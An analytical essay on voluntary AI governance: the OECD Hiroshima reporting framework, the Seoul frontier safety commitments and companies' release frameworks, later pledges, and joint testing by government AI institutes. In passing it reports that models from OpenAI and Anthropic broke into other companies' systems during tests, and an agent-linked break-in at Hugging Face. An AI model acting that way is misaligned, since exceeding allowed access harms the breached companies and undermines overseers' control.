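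The questions most relevant to release decisions are in the two sections on risk. They cover how a developer tests a system to judge its "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", with red-teaming (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses) as an example, and whether and how the developer uses independent outside experts. Another question is "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" Neither section includes a question about whether a test result has ever delayed or stopped a release.

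Almost any organisation that works with AI can file a report. OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for example, filed the same form. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 of the reports for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They explain that the framework is open to developers and deployers of "advanced" AI systems, which the OECD defines broadly enough to include most AI. Organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation.

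The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every twelve months. The OECD's announcements, however, only invite organisations to update their reports annually. The OECD publishes each report in full. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

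Organisations that file can appear on the OECD's website under a Hiroshima brand. The OECD states that a listing does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) noted at the launch that no binding law backs either document. The OECD may delist an organisation if it misses its yearly report, ignores a request for more information, or is found to have acted in a way that does not match its report. That last ground is hard to enforce because the OECD has no routine way to detect a mismatch and would have to learn of it from a journalist, a rival or the organisation itself.

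### Who has filed

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. By May 2026 there were 25, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI Is Still Looking for Speakers to Become a Global Standard*, a French trade-press article, calls this a modest result for a project backed by the G7's leading economies.

The OECD opened version 2.0 of the form in late May 2026. According to Akinai, 31 organisations, seven of them Japanese, had filed reports under the new version by 2 October. That is more than the 25 that used the old form in fifteen months, but fewer than the 57 pledges Japan's ministry counted at the launch.

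The table shows the main Western developers. The pledges come from the list the OECD (2026) published with the new version. Some developers may have filed since without being on that list, or may be on it without having filed.

| Developer | Filed under version 1.0 | Pledged in May 2026 to use version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, but after the first round | Yes |
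| Anthropic | Yes | Not listed |
| Google | Yes | Not listed |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Not listed |
| xAI | No | Not listed |

Amazon promised to take part in the first round of reporting, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, but it is not among the 19 participants listed in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

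Google and Amazon filed under the first version but did not join the Paris declaration of November 2026. A company that wants to look cooperative may find it easier to accept a questionnaire about existing practice than a list of commitments. Meta and xAI have neither filed nor joined the declaration. No Chinese developer appears among the 25 early filers or on the list of pledges.

Governments have signed up to support the Hiroshima process faster than companies have. Japan set up a Friends Group for supporting countries in May 2024, and it had 69 members plus the EU by August 2026. The Partners Community, a companion group for companies and international bodies, grew from 36 members in February 2026 to 52 in October, according to Japan's ministry. Joining either group takes much less work than filing a report. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations on the task force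 that advised on the reporting form, fewer than half had completed it.

The Friends Group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026. The *Summary of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes it as a set of voluntary activities for the following year, mostly workshops, seminars and shared web pages. As one of these activities, the ministry planned a study with Singapore's media regulator and Fayston Preparatory School of how well the reporting form fits with national frameworks. The plan may lead more organizations to file reports, but member governments are not asked to act on them.

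### What version 2.0 changed

Every question in Version 1.0 took a free-text answer, which gave companies a lot of freedom in how they responded. The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one concentrated on particular models, and ten did both. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. Two companies' answers about their tests were often hard to compare because they described different things.

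Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions, several of which now combine tick boxes with a written explanation. Model developers, application developers and deployers now answer different sets of questions instead of sharing one form. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Bogen and colleagues had recommended mixing structured and open questions and splitting the form by role. They had also asked for more numbers and for clear statements of which parts of a report an outsider has audited. The OECD's staff still do not check the substance of the reports.

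According to the OECD's press release, the changes to the form "extend its reach beyond large model developers". The pledge list consists mostly of small French firms, along with the Paris transport operator RATP and the online clothes shop Zalando. Broader participation makes sense if the aim is good practice across the economy, but it does little for anyone who mainly wants to know how a handful of companies test their most capable models. It will also make averages across all the reports less informative about those companies.

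The tick-box answers can be counted. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi report that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the model, the tools and data an agent can reach, and the other systems it connects to.

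That last number is the most useful result of the new version so far, because it gives buyers and regulators something specific to ask about. The danger in July's break-in at Hugging Face came partly from what the agents could reach, which an assessment of the model alone could have missed. The other 18 organisations may carry out wider assessments without having described them, and most of the 31 do not build frontier models.

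The OECD originally wanted reports for its next full analysis by 1 September 2026, but its *Inside AI risk management* notes that the deadline is now 15 January 2027. A proper comparison of the two versions will therefore have to wait.

### The OECD's reading of the first reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports. The OECD's web page about the framework gives the number as 25, which was the total several months later. They grouped the organisations' answers under the form's seven headings and described the common practices, calling the results "preliminary insights".

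Japan's ministry drew on that paper for its guide, which goes through the form question by question. The guide reports that many organisations assess risk by sorting risks into levels, such as prohibited, high, medium and low, with thresholds between them. These thresholds usually classify uses of AI, unlike the capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards for a frontier model. Many organisations assess risk at several stages, from design to monitoring after release, and emphasise adversarial testing. Many also combine measurements, such as bias scores, with expert judgement.

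Organisations differ more in their use of outside testing. Many value the views of outside researchers, and some contract out their tests or compare an outsider's results with their own, but others use no outside body. Many test in controlled environments, often separate from their live systems, and a few give outside testers access to these environments.

These findings are limited because the organisations described themselves, and only those willing to report publicly took part. The ministry's summary uses "many" and "some" without giving numbers. Of the first 19 filers, only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that matter most for frontier safety, and a practice that most filers share may not be common among these four. The reports were also the first anyone had filed, so they cannot show that transparency grew, although the news service Zawya carried the OECD's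 announcement under the title *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

The ministry's guide for new filers also makes the next round of reports harder to interpret. For most questions, the guide lists things an answer might include. For the question on testing, these are red-teaming, stress tests and regression tests (which check that an update has not broken something), among others. This will help a small company filing for the first time. But if the next reports resemble one another more closely, that could be because practice has converged or because everybody has read the same guide.

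### What a reader can check

Bogen and colleagues found that developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) filled out the same form in different ways. Some wrote at length about governance, relied heavily on documents they had published themselves, and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links.

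For example, two developers might answer the question about outside experts differently. Developer A writes three paragraphs on its commitment to independent review and the committee that arranges it, but includes nothing a reader can look up. Developer B writes one line and links to a model's system card, a document describing the model's tests and limitations, which names the outside organisation that tested it. A reader can check B's answer by looking for an account published by the tester, and can compare the date of the test with the date of the release.

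A company can also rewrite a linked page after filing, so Bogen and colleagues want companies to put the information in the form itself, even if they have to paste it in. Readers would not learn from either A's answer or B's how long the testers had, what the developer kept from them, or whether their findings changed anything about the launch.

Most organisations that filed reports did not clearly separate measures already in force from ones they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming programmes but seldom gave error rates or benchmark results. This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encouraged a simple yes. The large developers under the most public scrutiny, which could have written the most, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms.

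One very small company gave the OECD a more specific answer, saying that it examines each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach" and what the tool could do without human action. This is a good description of what to look for, and a customer could ask the company for an example. But the answer does not show whether the company has ever rejected a tool.

### Do the reports match conduct?

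Two groups outside the OECD have studied the reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that filed, mostly Japanese companies and four American ones. Bogen and colleagues collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had not filed. Both studies explain why companies take part and what they find difficult. Neither compared what the companies wrote with what they did, which would require access to internal records or substantial outside evidence.

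Some of that evidence came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other companies' systems during tests, had both filed reports in 2025 on a form that asked about secure test environments. A reader who relied on those reports to judge whether the companies' tests were contained would have had no warning. The reports may still have been accurate, because security that a company describes accurately can fail, and both companies had changed their models and tests since filing. The break-ins also don't show that filing makes a company careless, since the companies with models capable of such break-ins are also the most likely to file.

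The form did not bring the incidents to light either. GovAI, a research organisation, writes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of them through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A yearly questionnaire is poorly suited to announcing a break-in, but it could be a good place to explain afterwards what had changed. The OECD's rules allow it to ask for an extra report between the yearly ones, and a break-in would be an obvious reason to do so.

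### What the reports might still be good for

A company faces almost no consequences for a poor answer. The OECD will publish it, nobody will grade it, and the company can still appear under the brand. Companies may also prefer this arrangement. When the Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies would resist closer comparison if it exposed gaps in their practices.

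A company can even improve its reputation before it files a report. The software company OpenText (2026) announced on 29 May, the day after the new version's launch, that it had "today joined" the framework, calling it a way to "demonstrate alignment" with the G7 code. At that point it had only made a pledge, and the first reports under version 2.0 came in June.

The case for the reports rests on who might use them. A business choosing between two AI suppliers can read how each one handles incidents and then ask for the answer to be written into the contract. An insurer could treat the form as part of an application for cover, where a false answer might void the policy. Regulators would get a common vocabulary, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* already discusses where the form fits with the EU's rules. If governments gave weight to a good report when buying AI, as Bogen and colleagues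 suggest, the reports would start to matter commercially. These uses depend on buyers knowing that the reports exist, and about half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail.

Some of the benefit may come simply from filling in the form. Participants told researchers that it helped them clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. This is a modest change in conduct, and only the companies themselves have reported it.

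The G7 chair's statement of October 2026 also named the framework among the existing work that members could draw on, alongside the network of AI institutes and the standards bodies. Japan's minister, whose government has the most invested in the process, said it needed to respond quickly to new risks.

There is good evidence that the Hiroshima instruction produced the form. The leaders' text led to the code, the ministers at Trento asked for monitoring, and the OECD built what they asked for. The case that the form has changed how frontier developers test and release models is much weaker. By METR's dating, the first company safety protocols came out a month before the code, and the largest developers answered many of the form's questions by pointing to documents they had already published. The form is more likely to affect a company that has never written down how it handles AI risk. Version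 2.0 was designed to bring in more companies like that, but few of them will ever train a frontier model.

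## The Seoul commitments and the rules companies set for releasing models

In its questions on risk, the OECD did not ask companies whether a test had ever stopped a release. Several of the companies that filled in the form had already promised that some test results would stop one. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but only the companies made promises in them.

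### What the companies promised

The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents. The companies undertake to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, and they make eight numbered commitments. Four of these bear directly on releases:

- They will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
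- They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
- They will describe the safeguards that are meant to keep risks within the thresholds. These include security for the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy).
- They will set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below it.

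The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the Seoul commitments, but not in the sentence about stopping, which has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. The weak point is that each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. A closing definition was meant to limit this: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Companies may change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons.

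This is close to a release norm, with a blank where the threshold should be.

### Who signed and who published

Four companies joined the commitments after the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added names on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen.

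The scores in the table come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, graded the text of all twelve published frameworks.

| Company | Safety framework by December 2025 | Score for its text | Signed the Paris declaration of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes, before Seoul | 34% | Yes |
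| OpenAI | Yes, before Seoul | 33% | Yes |
| Google | Yes, before Seoul | 20% | No |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | No |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | No |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Yes |
| Nvidia (joined later) | Yes | 16% | No |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | No |
| Magic (joined later) | Yes | 11% | No |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | No |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Yes |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing AI governance | – | No |
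| Samsung Electronics | Only for AI that runs on its devices | – | No |
| Mistral AI | No | – | Yes |
| 01.AI (joined later) | No | – | No |
| Inflection AI | No | – | No |
| MiniMax (joined later) | No | – | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | – | No |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No | – | No |

The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. An early, undated edition of METR's list shows eleven companies with a framework, though xAI had only a draft, and shows Nvidia without one. If that edition reflects the position at the deadline, about half of the twenty signatories were on time, including ten of the original sixteen. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI only just made it, publishing within about a week of the summit.

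Some companies published frameworks that left out things they had promised to include. METR checked the twelve frameworks for common elements and found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Nineteen months after Seoul, only six of the twenty signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had a public framework with all three, which were the main things they had promised. That count is generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present and did not grade how firmly the company had worded it.

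### How a framework governs a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a convenient example because its steps are fairly distinct. The details here come from Version 2, the edition METR compared in December 2025.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, a plausible way a model's capabilities could lead to severe harm. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

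Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new model is High. In this invented trial, it recruits 100 people with a basic scientific background and gives them a planning task. Fifty use the tools available in 2021, and the other fifty also have the model, with its safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Experts judge 5 of the 50 plans made without the model to be workable, and 20 of the 50 made with it, so the success rate rises from 10% to 40%. The threshold gives no figure for what counts as "meaningful", so OpenAI's staff have to decide whether this increase qualifies.

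If they decide that the model is High, OpenAI cannot release it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. Safeguards against misuse should resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), catch harmful use through monitoring, and limit the sensitive abilities to vetted users. OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways of testing them, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly commit to implementing them. OpenAI also sets no passing mark, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

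Finally, OpenAI decides whether to release the model. If the model were rated Critical, OpenAI would also need safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release, and it has committed to "halt further development" if it lacks them. But another clause allows OpenAI to weigh its safeguards against what competitors do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI can argue that its own release adds little risk, even though the total risk may by then be high.

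OpenAI's own staff make the judgement at each of these steps. An outsider could confirm that the company followed the sequence and still disagree with the outcome.

### How specific the thresholds are

The Seoul commitments do not specify what kind of threshold a company should use. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold describes how much risk is too much. For example, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the likelihood of criminals using AI to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to use them to set capability thresholds, and then to base most decisions on capabilities.

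Stelling and colleagues found no company that had stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company gives a probability. Without one, two companies with identically worded frameworks could accept very different risks. If one accepted a 1 in 100 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and the other accepted only a 1 in a million chance, the expected deaths would be 10 a year for the first and 0.001 for the second.

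The scoring used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. This is a more useful comparison than 100%, because the benchmark is deliberately more demanding than anything the AI industry does now.

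Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on having numerical thresholds. OpenAI has one of the few, which covers AI that improves itself and is met when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The halting clauses are also weak. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which weakens the case for relying on those evaluators to make up for vague thresholds.

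These scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company will score well if it writes a good framework and ignores it, and badly if its internal practice is careful but its framework is thin. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an independent panel grades nine companies on their conduct as well as their written rules. The panel covers six areas, including safety frameworks, and works from public information and what the companies provide. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose to fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered, the same three companies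 led with the same range of grades, and xAI and DeepSeek had grades in the D range.

All of the top four companies had signed at Seoul, but so had two of the three that failed, xAI and Mistral. A signature is therefore a weak guide to a company's grade. Having a framework with thresholds and both halting clauses is a better guide, since the top four all had one in December 2025 and none of the other five did.

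### Releases in dispute

Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card with its safety test results some weeks later. In the card, Google reported that the model had improved so much on cyber attack tasks that it had passed an "early warning alert threshold", as Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* recounts. Google sets this alert below the capability threshold so that it has time to prepare before a later model crosses that threshold.

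In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They complained that the company had released the model without publishing its safety tests and had been unclear about the role of government testers. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, some by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google had described the March version as experimental.

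Google promised at Seoul to assess risks before deployment, and nobody has shown that it failed to. It also promised "public transparency" on how it carried out the commitments, which set no date for publishing results, and it undertook to explain how, "if at all", governments take part. So Google can claim to have complied. But publishing is meant to let outsiders judge a release, and if the model card comes out weeks later, they can't do that until the model is already in use. The text does not quite support the parliamentarians' charge of a breach, but I think they have the better argument on timing, and that most people outside Google would agree.

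xAI's conduct is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August. It may have had good technical reasons, such as benchmarks that no longer measured anything dangerous. But once the thresholds had gone, nobody outside could use them to say whether the next model had crossed a line, and that was the one thing the closing definition at Seoul was meant to guarantee.

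### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later numbered versions, up to 3.4. The major change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

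Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company does little good if others keep developing. The careful developer falls behind, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's old pledge was already conditional. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. In February 2026 the company made this reasoning, previously an exception, central to the policy.

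On paper, the new version of Anthropic's policy conflicts with the Seoul commitments. Companies at Seoul reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. But that right covers only how a company meets the commitments, and one of the commitments is to stop when safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, whatever rivals do. The two would conflict in practice only if Anthropic went on developing a model that it considered too dangerous by its own thresholds, and no outside body has the job of ruling on that.

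Twenty companies had promised in Seoul to stop, but Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, still did not count on the others to do so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's index had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

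One argument for the rewrite is that a company under commercial pressure may be more likely to keep a modest promise than a drastic one. Regular risk reports also give outsiders information before a crisis. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is at least consistent with the view that a pause would work only if other companies joined. But the rewrite dropped the promise to stop, which was the part of the policy that outsiders could most easily have caught Anthropic breaking.

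### How far Seoul caused the frameworks

In August 2024, METR noted that three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before they signed. Google DeepMind published its policy only days before the summit, so the summit may have sped it up. The summit cannot explain the other two policies. The Seoul commitments seem to borrow from them, since Anthropic's policy already included thresholds, safeguards and a halting clause.

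The best evidence that the commitments affected the nine companies that published afterwards is the timing. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published within about a week of a deadline the commitments had set, and it is hard to think of another reason why they would all have published then. They might well have published something eventually, as customers and regulators took more interest, but probably later.

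The three earlier frameworks scored an average of 29% for their content, and the nine later ones averaged 16%. A company that writes a framework because a summit is coming has reason to finish it on time, but much less reason to set strict limits on itself.

Among Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. When Stelling and colleagues counted, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which had signed, had not published one, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed. With so few companies, this is a weak test, but it suggests that a summit pledge works mainly where customers, journalists and officials already expect a framework.

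The Seoul commitments most likely led some companies to adopt an existing framework format sooner than they otherwise would have, but had little influence on how strict those companies made their frameworks. The commitments' effect is harder to judge after 2025, because European and Californian rules now give the largest developers a legal reason to have a framework.

### The pledges of late 2026

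Nine companies signed the Paris declaration in November 2026. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had also signed at Seoul. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia had not, and none of these four competes with OpenAI or Anthropic in developing the most advanced models.

The declaration's commitment to shutdown mechanisms is a useful addition to the Seoul text. But the declaration contains no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back when its risks are too high, so a company can honour it by building an off switch without deciding when to use it. The Seoul commitments include a rule for stopping but don't require companies to build the means to do so. A company that kept both promises would be safer than one that kept only one. When the declaration came out, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit noted that it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced.

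The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are less demanding. King Charles III invited technology executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then held confidential consultations with them and published ten principles, which the king launched at Buckingham Palace. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people should keep making decisions about killing, criminal convictions and access to health care. For frontier models, the principles call for rigorous testing before deployment and international agreement on red lines, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. The foundation says its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

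It is unclear who signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. According to Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026), a much weaker source, the companies agreed to the principles and helped draft them, but none formally signed. Signing would have made little difference, since there is no enforcement and no reporting duty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation", according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

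Google, Nvidia and Amazon all took part in the Dumfries House process, though none of them had signed in Paris a month earlier. More large developers seem willing to be associated with a text when it requires less of them. Neither text has a deadline, unlike the accord that several developers signed with the White House in September.

The record on outside testing suggests that repeating a pledge adds little. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access. A month later, the companies at Seoul promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and in Paris, two and a half years on, developers again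 promised to support them "where appropriate". The wording did not get firmer. Access may have improved in practice, but the pledges are not evidence of that.

A repeated pledge can still be useful if it brings in new companies or, like the Paris commitment on shutdown mechanisms, covers a danger that the earlier text missed. It also gives critics a new date and signature to hold a company to. But someone has to check first whether the company kept its old promise. Mistral pledged at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR and Stelling and colleagues both listed it among the companies that had not done so, and it finished last in the 2026 index, yet it was still able to sign in Paris that November. The French hosts could have asked each Seoul signatory for its framework before accepting a new signature. This would have taken little effort, though it might have lost them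 the signature of France's best-known AI company.

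## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Where outside testing of a company's AI models is promised, the government tester is usually an AI institute, a public body with staff who can test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and other countries followed, according to TIME.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. They commended the existing institutes and listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and writing tests together. The text published by the UK government ends with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but it sets no date and creates no body.

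The network opened six months later anyway, in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. According to a November 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, the ten members agreed on a mission statement and four areas of work, including best practice for testing and common ways of interpreting results. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These are principles rather than a technical standard, since almost any assessment could be described as all six. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes rather than on testing for dangerous abilities.

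Membership in the international network of AI safety institutes did not depend on signing the Seoul statement. Italy and Germany had signed and were potential members, but the United States announced in September 2024 that Kenya, which had not signed, would fill the last spot, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the network's mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs.

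### Which institutes the statements caused

| Network member | When its institute began | Compared with the Seoul statement, May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Announced November 2023 | Before |
| United States | Announced November 2023 | Before |
| Japan | February 2024 | Before |
| European Union | AI Office with a safety unit, by spring 2024 | Before |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Same month |
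| Canada | November 2024 | After, but with money from the April 2024 budget |
| South Korea | November 2024 | After |
| France | January 2025 | After |
| Kenya | Named as a member in September 2024 | After |
| Australia | Dedicated institute by 2026 | After |

The Seoul statement can't have led to the creation of the institutes at the top of the table. Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next* (2024) describes the statement as building on those institutes and on existing agreements between the American institute and its British and European counterparts. Canada had also decided to create its institute before the Seoul summit. The Bletchley summit is more likely to have prompted the early institutes, although Britain and the United States must have planned theirs before announcing them there.

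Hosting a summit seems to have mattered more than signing a text. Britain, South Korea and France each opened an institute within about six months of their own summit. A government preparing to host ministers and chief executives for talks on testing has an obvious reason to set up a testing body. Three cases don't prove much, but Australia, which signed at Seoul and did not host a summit, took far longer to create a dedicated institute. Kenya is the country most likely to have been influenced by the Network itself, because it was invited without having signed an earlier text.

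### Three joint tests

The Network has published three exercises in which members tested the same models.

| | Pilot, October–November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two agents for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, names withheld |
| Tests | Maths, reading and multilingual benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm | About 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks, and two hacking benchmarks |
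| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Singapore, France and South Korea; for hacking, the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia |
| Headline result | Scores up to 9 points apart on one test | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | Best pass rates of about 57% and 35% |

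The pilot's organisers knew that strong models already scored near the top on at least two of its three benchmarks. They wanted to find out whether three teams testing the same model would get the same scores.

Government AI institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States got different scores when they tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The British and American margins of error were about half a point, so chance could not explain the gap. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same eight. The teams swapped code and logs, read the transcripts together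 and traced the gap to two settings: the limit on answer length and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. If the limit cut the model off just before it gave its final answer, the software found no answer and marked it wrong. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A second gap in scores was harder to resolve because no team had made a mistake. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the American team scored 82.7 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason first and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the other two are closer to what it does with little help. If a company had set a capability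 threshold of 80 on this test, the model would have crossed it in the American result but not in the others. The teams' solution was to report a range of scores across prompting methods, and they discussed agreeing on a method before testing.

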